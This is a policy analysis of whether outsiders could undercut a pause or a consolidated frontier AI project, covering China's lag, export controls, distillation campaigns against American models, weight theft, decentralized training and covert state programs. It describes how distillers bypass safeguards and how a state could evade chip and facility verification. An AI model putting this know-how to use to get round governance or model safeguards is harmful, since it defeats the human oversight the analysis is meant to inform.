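All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A government considering a pause would want to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which can be much longer if the follower is improving more slowly. Extending Moonshot's trend, scaling01 projected that the company would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the model was announced. The trend for Chinese models as a group gave March 2027, or 11 months. Both are longer than the roughly six months that Scher and colleagues estimated. The projections assume that Chinese developers keep their present pace, which they might not manage during a pause, with no newer American models to learn from.

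### What export controls changed

The controls are meant to limit the number and quality of chips that Chinese developers can use. They do not cover algorithms or data, and they have had gaps from the start. Nvidia responded to the first rules with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower links to other chips. DeepSeek reported that it used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model it built R1 on. The US government banned H800 exports to China in October 2023, but many had already arrived by then, and smugglers supplied others.

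The clearest effect is on the size of training runs. Epoch estimates that most of the leading Chinese models of 2025 were trained with between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimates for the largest American models are much higher, though much less certain, at about 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. The best Chinese companies therefore used roughly a tenth to a hundredth as much training compute. The United States also has more than ten times as many AI data centers as any other country, according to Caixin Global's account of the AI Index.

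In November 2025 the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of Grok 4, which was four months older and had used roughly a hundred times as much compute. General progress in algorithms would explain only a small part of this difference, since at the historical rate it reduces the compute needed for a given capability by about a third in four months. The rest must come from better engineering, from training on the outputs of stronger models, or from waste at xAI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) credits Chinese developers' success to the country's open approach, in which most companies publish their weights and others build on them. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

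The controls probably made Chinese companies somewhat more efficient, since a company with few chips has good reason to use them well. People often conclude from this that the controls backfired, but American companies can train efficiently too. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored almost the same as Moonshot's best model from the month before. A developer with ten times as many chips as its rival can adopt most of the rival's published techniques and keep its advantage in chips. It can also run more experiments and more copies of the finished model, which estimates of training compute don't include.

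The lag alone doesn't show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how far ahead or behind China would be without them. It is shorter than it was in 2024 but has never closed, so both critics and supporters of the controls can cite it. Better evidence comes from what happens to particular companies when their access to chips changes, and a new rule has recently provided some.

The older controls mainly covered shipments, so a Chinese company could rent restricted Nvidia chips in another country and use them over the internet. Alibaba reportedly used chips in a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Since November 19, 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licenses for remote access to large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or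 more, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule could further delay Z.ai's next flagship, which was already late for other reasons.

Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. As long as the frontier keeps moving, a company that releases a model five months behind it falls another month behind each month until its next release. With a release every six months, its lag would vary between 5 and 11 months and average 8, while with a release every year it would vary between 5 and 17 and average 11. China's overall lag would grow by less if Alibaba or DeepSeek released strong models in between, although their lags also grow between releases.

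It is too early to know whether the rule will have this effect. Unnamed sources told the press about Moonshot's expectation, which concerns a complete loss of access, and that would require enforcement in many countries. There are signs that the rule is having some impact. Malaysia planned to alert its data centers to blacklisted firms, and Asian data centers began asking American customers to take the place of Chinese ones. The rental price of one of Nvidia's newest chips fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, though prices can fall for other reasons.

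China's own chips are its most likely way around the controls in the long run. Huawei designs the best known ones, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. The Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, which has limited both the number of chips and their speed. Moonshot expects a delay of six months or more if it loses access to foreign data centers, which suggests that domestic supply is not yet sufficient. But each restriction gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, and a larger market would help Huawei improve. The controls may therefore be more useful to a regime that needs a longer lead over the next two or three years than to one that must hold back outsiders for decades.

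### Developers in other countries

No country outside the United States and China is close to the US frontier. The strongest recent model from anywhere else in Epoch's September data is Mistral Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral AI, which scored 142.5 in April 2026. OpenAI had reached that level about 16 months earlier, in December 2024. Chinese developers were roughly a year ahead of Mistral. Scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has not shown serious interest in doing so.

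The gap matters most for a coalition that includes both the United States and China, because the coalition's nearest open rival would start more than a year behind. Mistral's lag roughly matches the couple of years that Scher and colleagues guessed.

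## How much do distillation and stolen models help excluded developers?

The best Chinese companies have stayed within months of the US frontier with far less training compute. US security agencies and some American companies attribute this to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, a consolidated project could lengthen its lead by keeping its models away from outsiders. This would help much less if Chinese developers owe their position mainly to their own engineering. Outsiders could also steal a model's weights, which would give them far more than distillation does.

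### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "She put the kettle on the" is the text so far, a good model might give 70% to "stove," 20% to "table" and tiny probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the classic form of distillation in 2015. The developer records all the probabilities of the stronger model, or teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to match them. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible at every position in the text:

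loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every token. The loss is smallest when q(w) equals p(w) for every token, so the student learns both that "stove" is the most likely word and that "table" is a sensible alternative.

Outsiders can't do this with the leading American models, because the companies that sell access to them don't reveal the necessary probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation now usually means training on a teacher's written answers. The outsider sees only "stove," and the loss for that token becomes −log q(stove). If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to its probabilities, this loss averages out to the full sum above over many answers. A student can therefore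 learn the same things from written answers, but it needs many more of them. The student's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and partly on the compute available to train it, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body.

A developer starts with a model it has trained on general text. It sends the teacher a large number of tasks, discards the poor answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable, because the final answer to a hard problem doesn't show how to reach it. This is partly why American companies now hide or summarize their models' reasoning. A teacher can also write practice tasks, grade the student's attempts and clean up data from other sources.

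### What a student can and can't learn

Distillation helps developers most with skills for which they have no training program of their own. Recent distillation campaigns have focused on programming, software tool use and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. But Lambert reports many cases in which a good teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse, so choosing and mixing the data is itself a research problem.

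Reinforcement learning is harder to replace. A model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The student has to make the attempts itself, since the purpose is to correct its own mistakes, and generating these attempts takes most of the compute. A developer with an excellent teacher model therefore still needs a lot of chips to build one of the best models.

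Safeguards don't carry over to the student either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. General reasoning seems to transfer, and the student can apply it to any subject. An outsider could thus gain capability without the original developer's precautions.

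A student model can surpass its teacher because its developer can keep only the teacher's best answers, combine several teachers and then continue with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. For a time, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was better than its larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. Surpassing the frontier is harder than surpassing a particular teacher, because an outsider can't start distilling a model until it is available, and by then the leading developer is already working on its successor.

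### What the accusers have counted

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It counts exchanges, each made up of a request to one of its Claude models and the response. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June the company told two US senators that Alibaba was responsible for another 28.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The widely quoted total of about 45 million comes from these two disclosures, but Anthropic's September figures are much larger.

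| Company | February and June disclosures | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | No count | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | No count | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

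The columns can't simply be added together, because the two periods for Alibaba overlap. Better detection may also explain some of the growth.

Anthropic can count exchanges from its own records, but it has to infer who sent them from traces such as network addresses and account data. It says it has high confidence in these attributions. The Washington think tank SCSP points out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the figures remain one company's allegations. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls.

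The effect on Chinese models is much harder to establish. Lambert guesses that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly 75 to 190 times as many as the comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on. Alibaba probably didn't need that much training data, so a large share of the exchanges may have served other purposes. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude for engineering and research on model design, and Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

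Anthropic also says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If so, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service during that time may have been testing Claude instead. Testers who ran Kimi's published weights themselves would not have had this problem.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make a broader accusation in a joint advisory from September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

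The agencies infer that distillation is important from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence of how much it improved the models. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but all three came out months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The agencies also list a model that OpenAI had published for anyone to download as one of Moonshot's teachers.

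Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. These documents show that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models, but they mostly concern smaller models and don't show how much the flagship models depend on those outputs.

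According to a US official, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July 2026 described distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is indeed common and not itself illegal. The American complaint is stronger where it concerns fake accounts and the terms of service, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

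### How much of the small lag is distillation?

People close to the subject disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on American models, while Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial even to the later stages of Chinese training. None of them estimated its effect in months.

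However, Lambert was responding to the February disclosure, and he dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. Anthropic's later count for DeepSeek is about 80 times as high and covers only two weeks. His doubts about Moonshot and MiniMax are harder to discount, because he accepted that they had collected enough data to improve their models meaningfully.

The timing of China's progress partly supports the engineering explanation. Chinese developers had done most of their catching up by January 2025, well before the huge distillation campaigns of 2026. But each answer may have been more valuable in early distillation. The Shanghai researchers needed only a few thousand answers from o1, and the US agencies say DeepSeek had begun its campaign by late 2024, just before it released R1.

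Distillation probably makes up for a shortage of compute more than a shortage of skill. An American company can use its own chips to generate and refine enormous amounts of training text. A Chinese company with fewer chips can get similar text from an American model, in effect using the American company's chips. It still has to train a capable model of its own first. Lambert notes that the Chinese companies' published research shows excellent systems for reinforcement learning, which they could not have obtained by copying answers.

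A better test is what happens when distillers can collect fewer answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced in October that new safeguards had reduced the supply. Early evidence suggested that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens, in particular, had fallen by 90% to 99%.

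Such a large reduction may still not be enough. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so a 99% cut would leave 30,000. If Lambert's guess about their length is right, Alibaba could still collect as many tokens as there are in the Olmo 3 training set within one to two months. With a 90% cut, it would need less than a week. The remaining exchanges might also be less useful if they contained only summaries of Claude's reasoning.

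The delay of Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is a first indication of the effect. Z.ai had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026 but did not, two people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, a delay of one or two months, but the new US rule on overseas computing then threatened to push the release into 2027.

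A delay of that size suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers by months rather than years, but the evidence is one anonymous person's account of one model. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 in the meantime by redesigning an older model. If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, the cause may be hard to identify, because the computing rule took effect only five weeks after Anthropic announced its results.

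### What a thief would gain

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself instead of samples of its work.

| | Distilling from written answers | Stealing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained | Part of the teacher's, at uneven quality | All of the model's |
| Need for a trained model to start from | Yes | No |
| Use of chips | Training the student, then running it | Running the stolen model |
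| Access to full probabilities | No | Yes |
| Safeguards | Do not carry over | Further training can remove many |
| Leader's training methods and data | No | No |

Stealing a model could cut the thief's lag behind the leader to zero on the day of the theft. A distiller could not get as close, because the thief might take a model that the company had not yet released. The benefit then fades as the leader builds better models, unless the thief can steal again or learn enough from the stolen model to keep up. The thief also needs enough chips to use the model. A state with a tenth of the leader's chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies, which would be a disadvantage if both were using AI to speed up their research.

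The weights of a large model fill a few terabytes, so an insider with unrestricted access could copy them easily. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five levels of security for protecting weights, defined by RAND, a US research institute. Level 1 keeps out amateurs and attackers who try many targets at random. The middle levels are meant to stop professional hackers, criminal groups and the ordinary operations of capable states. Level 5 would have to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's best intelligence services, with more than 1,000 people and years to prepare. Such a service could attack the network, recruit employees and tamper with equipment before it reached the data center.

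The best-known leaks were much less sophisticated. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In early 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. That year, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. None of these cases involved a foreign government stealing a frontier model's weights, but a government that succeeded would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

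The American companies have since invested heavily in protecting their weights, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). They have not necessarily aimed for level 5. The stricter security standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant to protect against most kinds of attacker, but not state programs that specifically targeted the company. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that same month that nobody had a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system once it was online.

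The distillation campaigns are a small reason for optimism. A company that had Claude's weights would not need thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers, so the accused companies probably did not have the weights in the summer of 2026. This is only weak evidence about whether Chinese intelligence services had them, since those services might not share what they stole.

### What consolidation would change

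A consolidated project could stop most new distillation by not offering its best models to the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. A private company would find it hard to withhold all its models, because it needs customers and its competitors would serve them. A government project could withhold them, but then the public couldn't use them. Forethought's proposal for an allied project would weaken this protection, because countries that agree to stop frontier training would get cheap access to the models, and some might secretly train their own models on the outputs.

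Consolidation would also stop distillers from switching to companies with weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to distill the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of that model's safeguards. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. As long as several companies offer similar models, the company with the weakest safeguards largely determines how well any of them can protect those skills.

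None of this would take back what outsiders already have. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distill from that developer's model. If its weights are public, they can also use its full output probabilities and query it as often as their chips allow.

Even a small illicit developer could do this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so training a model of 100 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is well below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. In principle, the sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unregistered could finish in eight or nine days. The student model would probably not get far beyond the best public model, so the danger depends mainly on how capable public models are when the regime begins.

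Consolidation has opposing effects on the risk of theft. A merged project would have one set of weights to guard and could probably guard it better. But a rival would concentrate all its spies on that project, and AI Frontiers argues that almost any effort to break in would seem justified. As an invented example, suppose that five frontier companies each have an independent 20% chance of losing their weights to a rival state over some period. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Even if the extra attention tripled the merged project's risk to 60%, theft would be slightly less likely than with five companies.

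However, the merged project would lose a larger lead if a theft succeeded. If the five companies were 5 months ahead of the rival, they could lose at most 5 months, and their expected loss would be about 3. If the merged project were 24 months ahead, its expected loss at a 60% risk of theft would be about 14 months. Its expected lead would still be almost 10 months, compared with less than 2 for the separate companies. But that average is misleading, because the project would have a lead of either two years or nothing, and it might plan a long pause for safety without knowing that its lead was gone.

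Staffing may be the hardest part of guarding a single project. By one count that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China. Security checks can take months or years, and strict isolation could drive away people who have other offers. Nevo thinks the strictest rules need to apply only to the small groups who work directly with the weights. That would make level 5 easier to staff, but it would protect the weights better than the ideas behind them, which a researcher can memorize and take elsewhere.

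Secrecy also has a downside for safety. A project that guards its methods closely enough to keep outsiders behind might withhold the fix for a dangerous flaw that their systems share with its own, especially if explaining the fix would reveal how its best models work.

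## Can frontier models be trained across many small sites?

An outsider who has distilled or stolen a model still needs chips to improve it. Proposals to restrict frontier AI mostly rely on finding those chips in large clusters, which frontier developers have needed until now. Since 2023, however, researchers have developed ways to train one model across separate sites over ordinary internet connections. These methods work, but the models volunteers have trained with them are far behind the frontier, mainly because the volunteers have too few chips.

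### Why developers train in one place

During training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. At every step, each group processes a different share of the data and calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's predictions. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. The chips have to update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

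A gradient contains one number for every weight, so these exchanges are enormous. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take around 5,000 years over typical home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the training run had about 235,000 steps.

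The chips also have to wait for one another, so a single broken chip can stall the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, which meant a failure roughly every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work only 58% of the time, even though it could continue without the broken chips.

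### How separate sites can train one model

Google's DiLoCo method, short for "distributed low-communication," makes the exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on different data for many steps, without contacting the others. The sites then compare their results with the weights they started from, and combine them:

new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − site's weights)

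If α is 1, the new weights are the average of all the sites' weights. DiLoCo also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which produced better models. Every site then copies the new weights and starts another round.

The original experiments allowed up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, so the sites needed about a five-hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Other methods make each exchange smaller. A site can send only the largest changes, round them coarsely and save the rest for a later exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compressed each exchange 146-fold this way and had sites train for 30 steps between exchanges. Together, the two methods reduced total traffic about 4,400-fold.

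The main drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the computation. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single-site run. This is a rough extrapolation from experiments with only a few sites.

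Google's newer tests look better. Douillard and colleagues divided the chips into eight groups and matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights. One model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8% on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% after ordinary training. These results don't necessarily contradict Epoch's figure, since a 1.5-fold difference in compute may barely affect such scores. The penalty seems to shrink as models grow, but the models tested were far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

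In Google's version, the groups no longer wait for one another. If one group breaks down, the others continue, and it catches up when it returns. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, this raised the share of useful work from 58% to 88%. The groups can also use different generations of chips, which could help a developer with a mix of old and new ones.

### One owner or many volunteers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several distant data centers. In decentralized training, many people contribute hardware and no central organization coordinates them. No project is yet fully decentralized in this sense, but several accept hardware from volunteers or paid contributors.

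Frontier developers already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. The main reason is that few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity to one customer. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link them across regions.

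A rich company may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The sites would exchange full gradients about every five seconds. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get enough power for it, because a single campus is simpler and more reliable.

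Even the smallest of these sites would draw 300 megawatts, about as much as 240,000 homes, so inspectors could find every one of them. Google has also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over slower links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). That model was also far below frontier size.

Decentralized projects face more obstacles, because their contributors have slower connections, come and go, and may cheat. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, but the project accepted updates from at most 20 at a time. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, and software tested samples of their updates to check whether they improved the model's predictions. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication,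 so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing.

Renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, and Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that requiring each participant to have them excludes almost everyone. The paper describes an alternative that gives each participant a few of the model's layers instead of a full copy, so a single older chip is enough to take part. The test run reached about 65% of the speed of a comparable data center. However, Cruz's company rented all 48 chips from data centers in the United States, so the run didn't show that the method works with untrusted volunteers.

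In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) go further and train each part of a model almost independently. So far they have tested this only on small models. In their simulations, model quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time.

### How far the public runs are from the frontier

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives the approximate compute of the main public runs. The figure for GPT-5 is Epoch AI's estimate.

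| Model | Year | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 2025 | Not public | Not public | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

GPT-5 took about 140 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much. Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B but used only about 1/700 as much compute, because Cruz's company stopped the run after two days to save money.

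The difference in capability is also large. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at 67.1% to 65.6%, but about 4 points lower on a test of common sense. It was therefore roughly level with a model that was 32 months old and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. However, Covenant-72B used only a little over half as much compute. Better data probably explains part of this, but the result suggests slow connections did not ruin the training.

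The shortage of chips was a much bigger limitation. Covenant-72B's batch sizes and round times imply about 80 days of training. At the same pace, the project would need around 30 years to perform as many operations as GPT-5's training run.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch doubts that they can, because the projects would have to gather an enormous number of chips.

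Epoch considers two precedents for how large such a network might become. Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing time to study proteins, could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed, about as much as GPT-4's training took. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so the same machines might achieve much less. The other precedent, Bitcoin's network, includes about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy an AI data center able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any known training run has used. But Bitcoin miners expect to be paid, and a decentralized AI project would have to find a similar source of income.

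Decentralized training appears to have grown more slowly than the trend since Epoch's forecast. Twentyfold growth from Consilience would mean a run of nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by late 2026. Covenant-72B, apparently still the largest completed run, used less than a tenth of that compute. In April 2026 the network that trained it was planning a model with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). If that run succeeds with a full set of training data, it could return decentralized training to the trend.

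### Do rules based on large clusters still work?

Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators like to target compute because they can detect it, restrict access to it and measure it. Low-communication training mainly threatens detection, because a rule that requires only large clusters to register could miss a run that used many small ones. Measurement was already weak because existing rules depend on developers' self-reported figures. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but European authorities have no independent way to check the total.

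Stopping a run could also become harder. A government that finds a dangerous project in one data center can order the owner to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralized network would have no such owner, and that the remaining participants could continue after some left. Developers of these networks recognize the problem but have not solved it.

Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect controls on chips to remain useful. Low-communication methods let developers put chips in more places but don't reduce the number they need. Decentralized projects are also unlikely to overtake the largest companies, which can copy any useful method. Epoch AI too doubts that decentralized projects will catch up, but it points out that if enforcement depends on large data centers, regulators can't expect to control models small enough for these projects to train.

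*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a simulation study for MIRI, found that cluster-based rules do have a gap, but that exploiting it becomes much more expensive at larger scales.

How much this matters depends on what a regime is trying to prevent. The largest public run used about 1/140 of the compute of GPT-5's, so a rule aimed only at frontier-scale training has a wide margin. The MIRI draft sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves much less room. Covenant-72B reached nearly half of that, though its contributors had no need to hide. The lower a regime sets its ceiling, the more it must rely on other tools, such as chip tracking and inspections.

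### Which outsiders gain the most

Rival states that develop AI openly gain relatively little from training across many sites, because they can build large data centers. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips rather than places to put them. Low-communication training could help them combine several sites or several generations of chips, but a developer with a fixed number of chips would usually do better to keep them together. Epoch's estimate of the penalty implies that an outsider with 1/100 of the leader's compute, spread over eight sites, would get the same result as with 1/150 of the leader's compute at one site.

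Private developers gain more, since people who could not afford a large cluster can pool their chips. An illicit project would find this harder than Covenant AI did, because it would need owners of expensive chips to join something illegal and could not advertise for them openly.

In principle, a covert state program has the most to gain from training across many small sites, because it has the strongest reason to avoid large ones. Unlike volunteers, it could also pay for its own chips and coordinate them centrally. It would still have to obtain enough chips, and it would need more of them because splitting up the work is less efficient.

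All these outsiders would find it easier to improve an existing model than to train a new one. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to spread out, because chips can generate a model's attempts at a task while communicating little and using slightly outdated weights. The INTELLECT-2 project trained an open-weight model with 32 billion weights this way, using more than 800 contributors' machines. Kryś and colleagues note that the resulting model seems to have performed worse than the one it started from, although the decentralized method may not have been the cause.

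At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the largest data center held less than 2% of them. The hardware for a very large decentralized run therefore exists, but most of it belongs to companies and governments with their own uses for it. An outsider would have to buy, rent or borrow a substantial share, and export controls can make that difficult wherever the chips would be located.

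## Could a state run a frontier AI program in secret?

A state that wanted to train frontier AI in secret would have to collect thousands of chips without anyone noticing, and then keep the people who used them from talking. It could probably hide a program with around 10,000 chips, but hiding one with hundreds of thousands would be much harder. Both judgments rest on public research, and intelligence services may be able to find more than outsiders know.

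### What the program has to hide

A covert program needs chips, a building, electricity, people and money, all of which leave traces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to look for these traces, half of which a government can use without the suspect's cooperation. The table lists the main methods and the likely ways around them.

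| What the state must hide | How others could find it | Ready now? | How the state could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and customs records, inspections of chip factories | Yes, if chipmakers cooperate | Stockpile early, smuggle, make its own |
| Movement of chips | Location signals from the chips | No, needs years of work | Extract a chip's secret key |
| Building | Satellite and infrared images | Yes, for large sites | Build underground or inside a factory |
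| Electricity | Grid records and meters | Yes, for large sites | Generate its own power |
| People | Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | Yes | Keep the staff small and isolated |
| Money | Bank reports of unusual payments | Yes | Use shell companies or secret budgets |

Spending is probably the weakest clue to a secret program. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million, which a large state could easily hide in its defense budget. Half a million chips would cost nearly $16 billion.

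### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. So few companies can make advanced chips that inspectors could watch nearly all production. Researchers at MIRI suggest installing cameras in the factories, counting components at each stage and checking that workers destroy the defective ones. Every finished chip should then turn up in a declared data center. China's chipmakers would have to admit inspectors too, or they could supply a covert program directly.

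Chips already in use are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced all but 4.5 million to specific companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the institute's draft agreement, but adds that nobody really knows. If the total is 20 million chips, inspectors would have to find between 97.5% and 99.95% of them for the guess to be right. The low end of the guess looks optimistic, because a 1% error in the records would amount to 200,000 chips. The number should fall as hidden chips break, but the researcher knows of no good estimate of how quickly.

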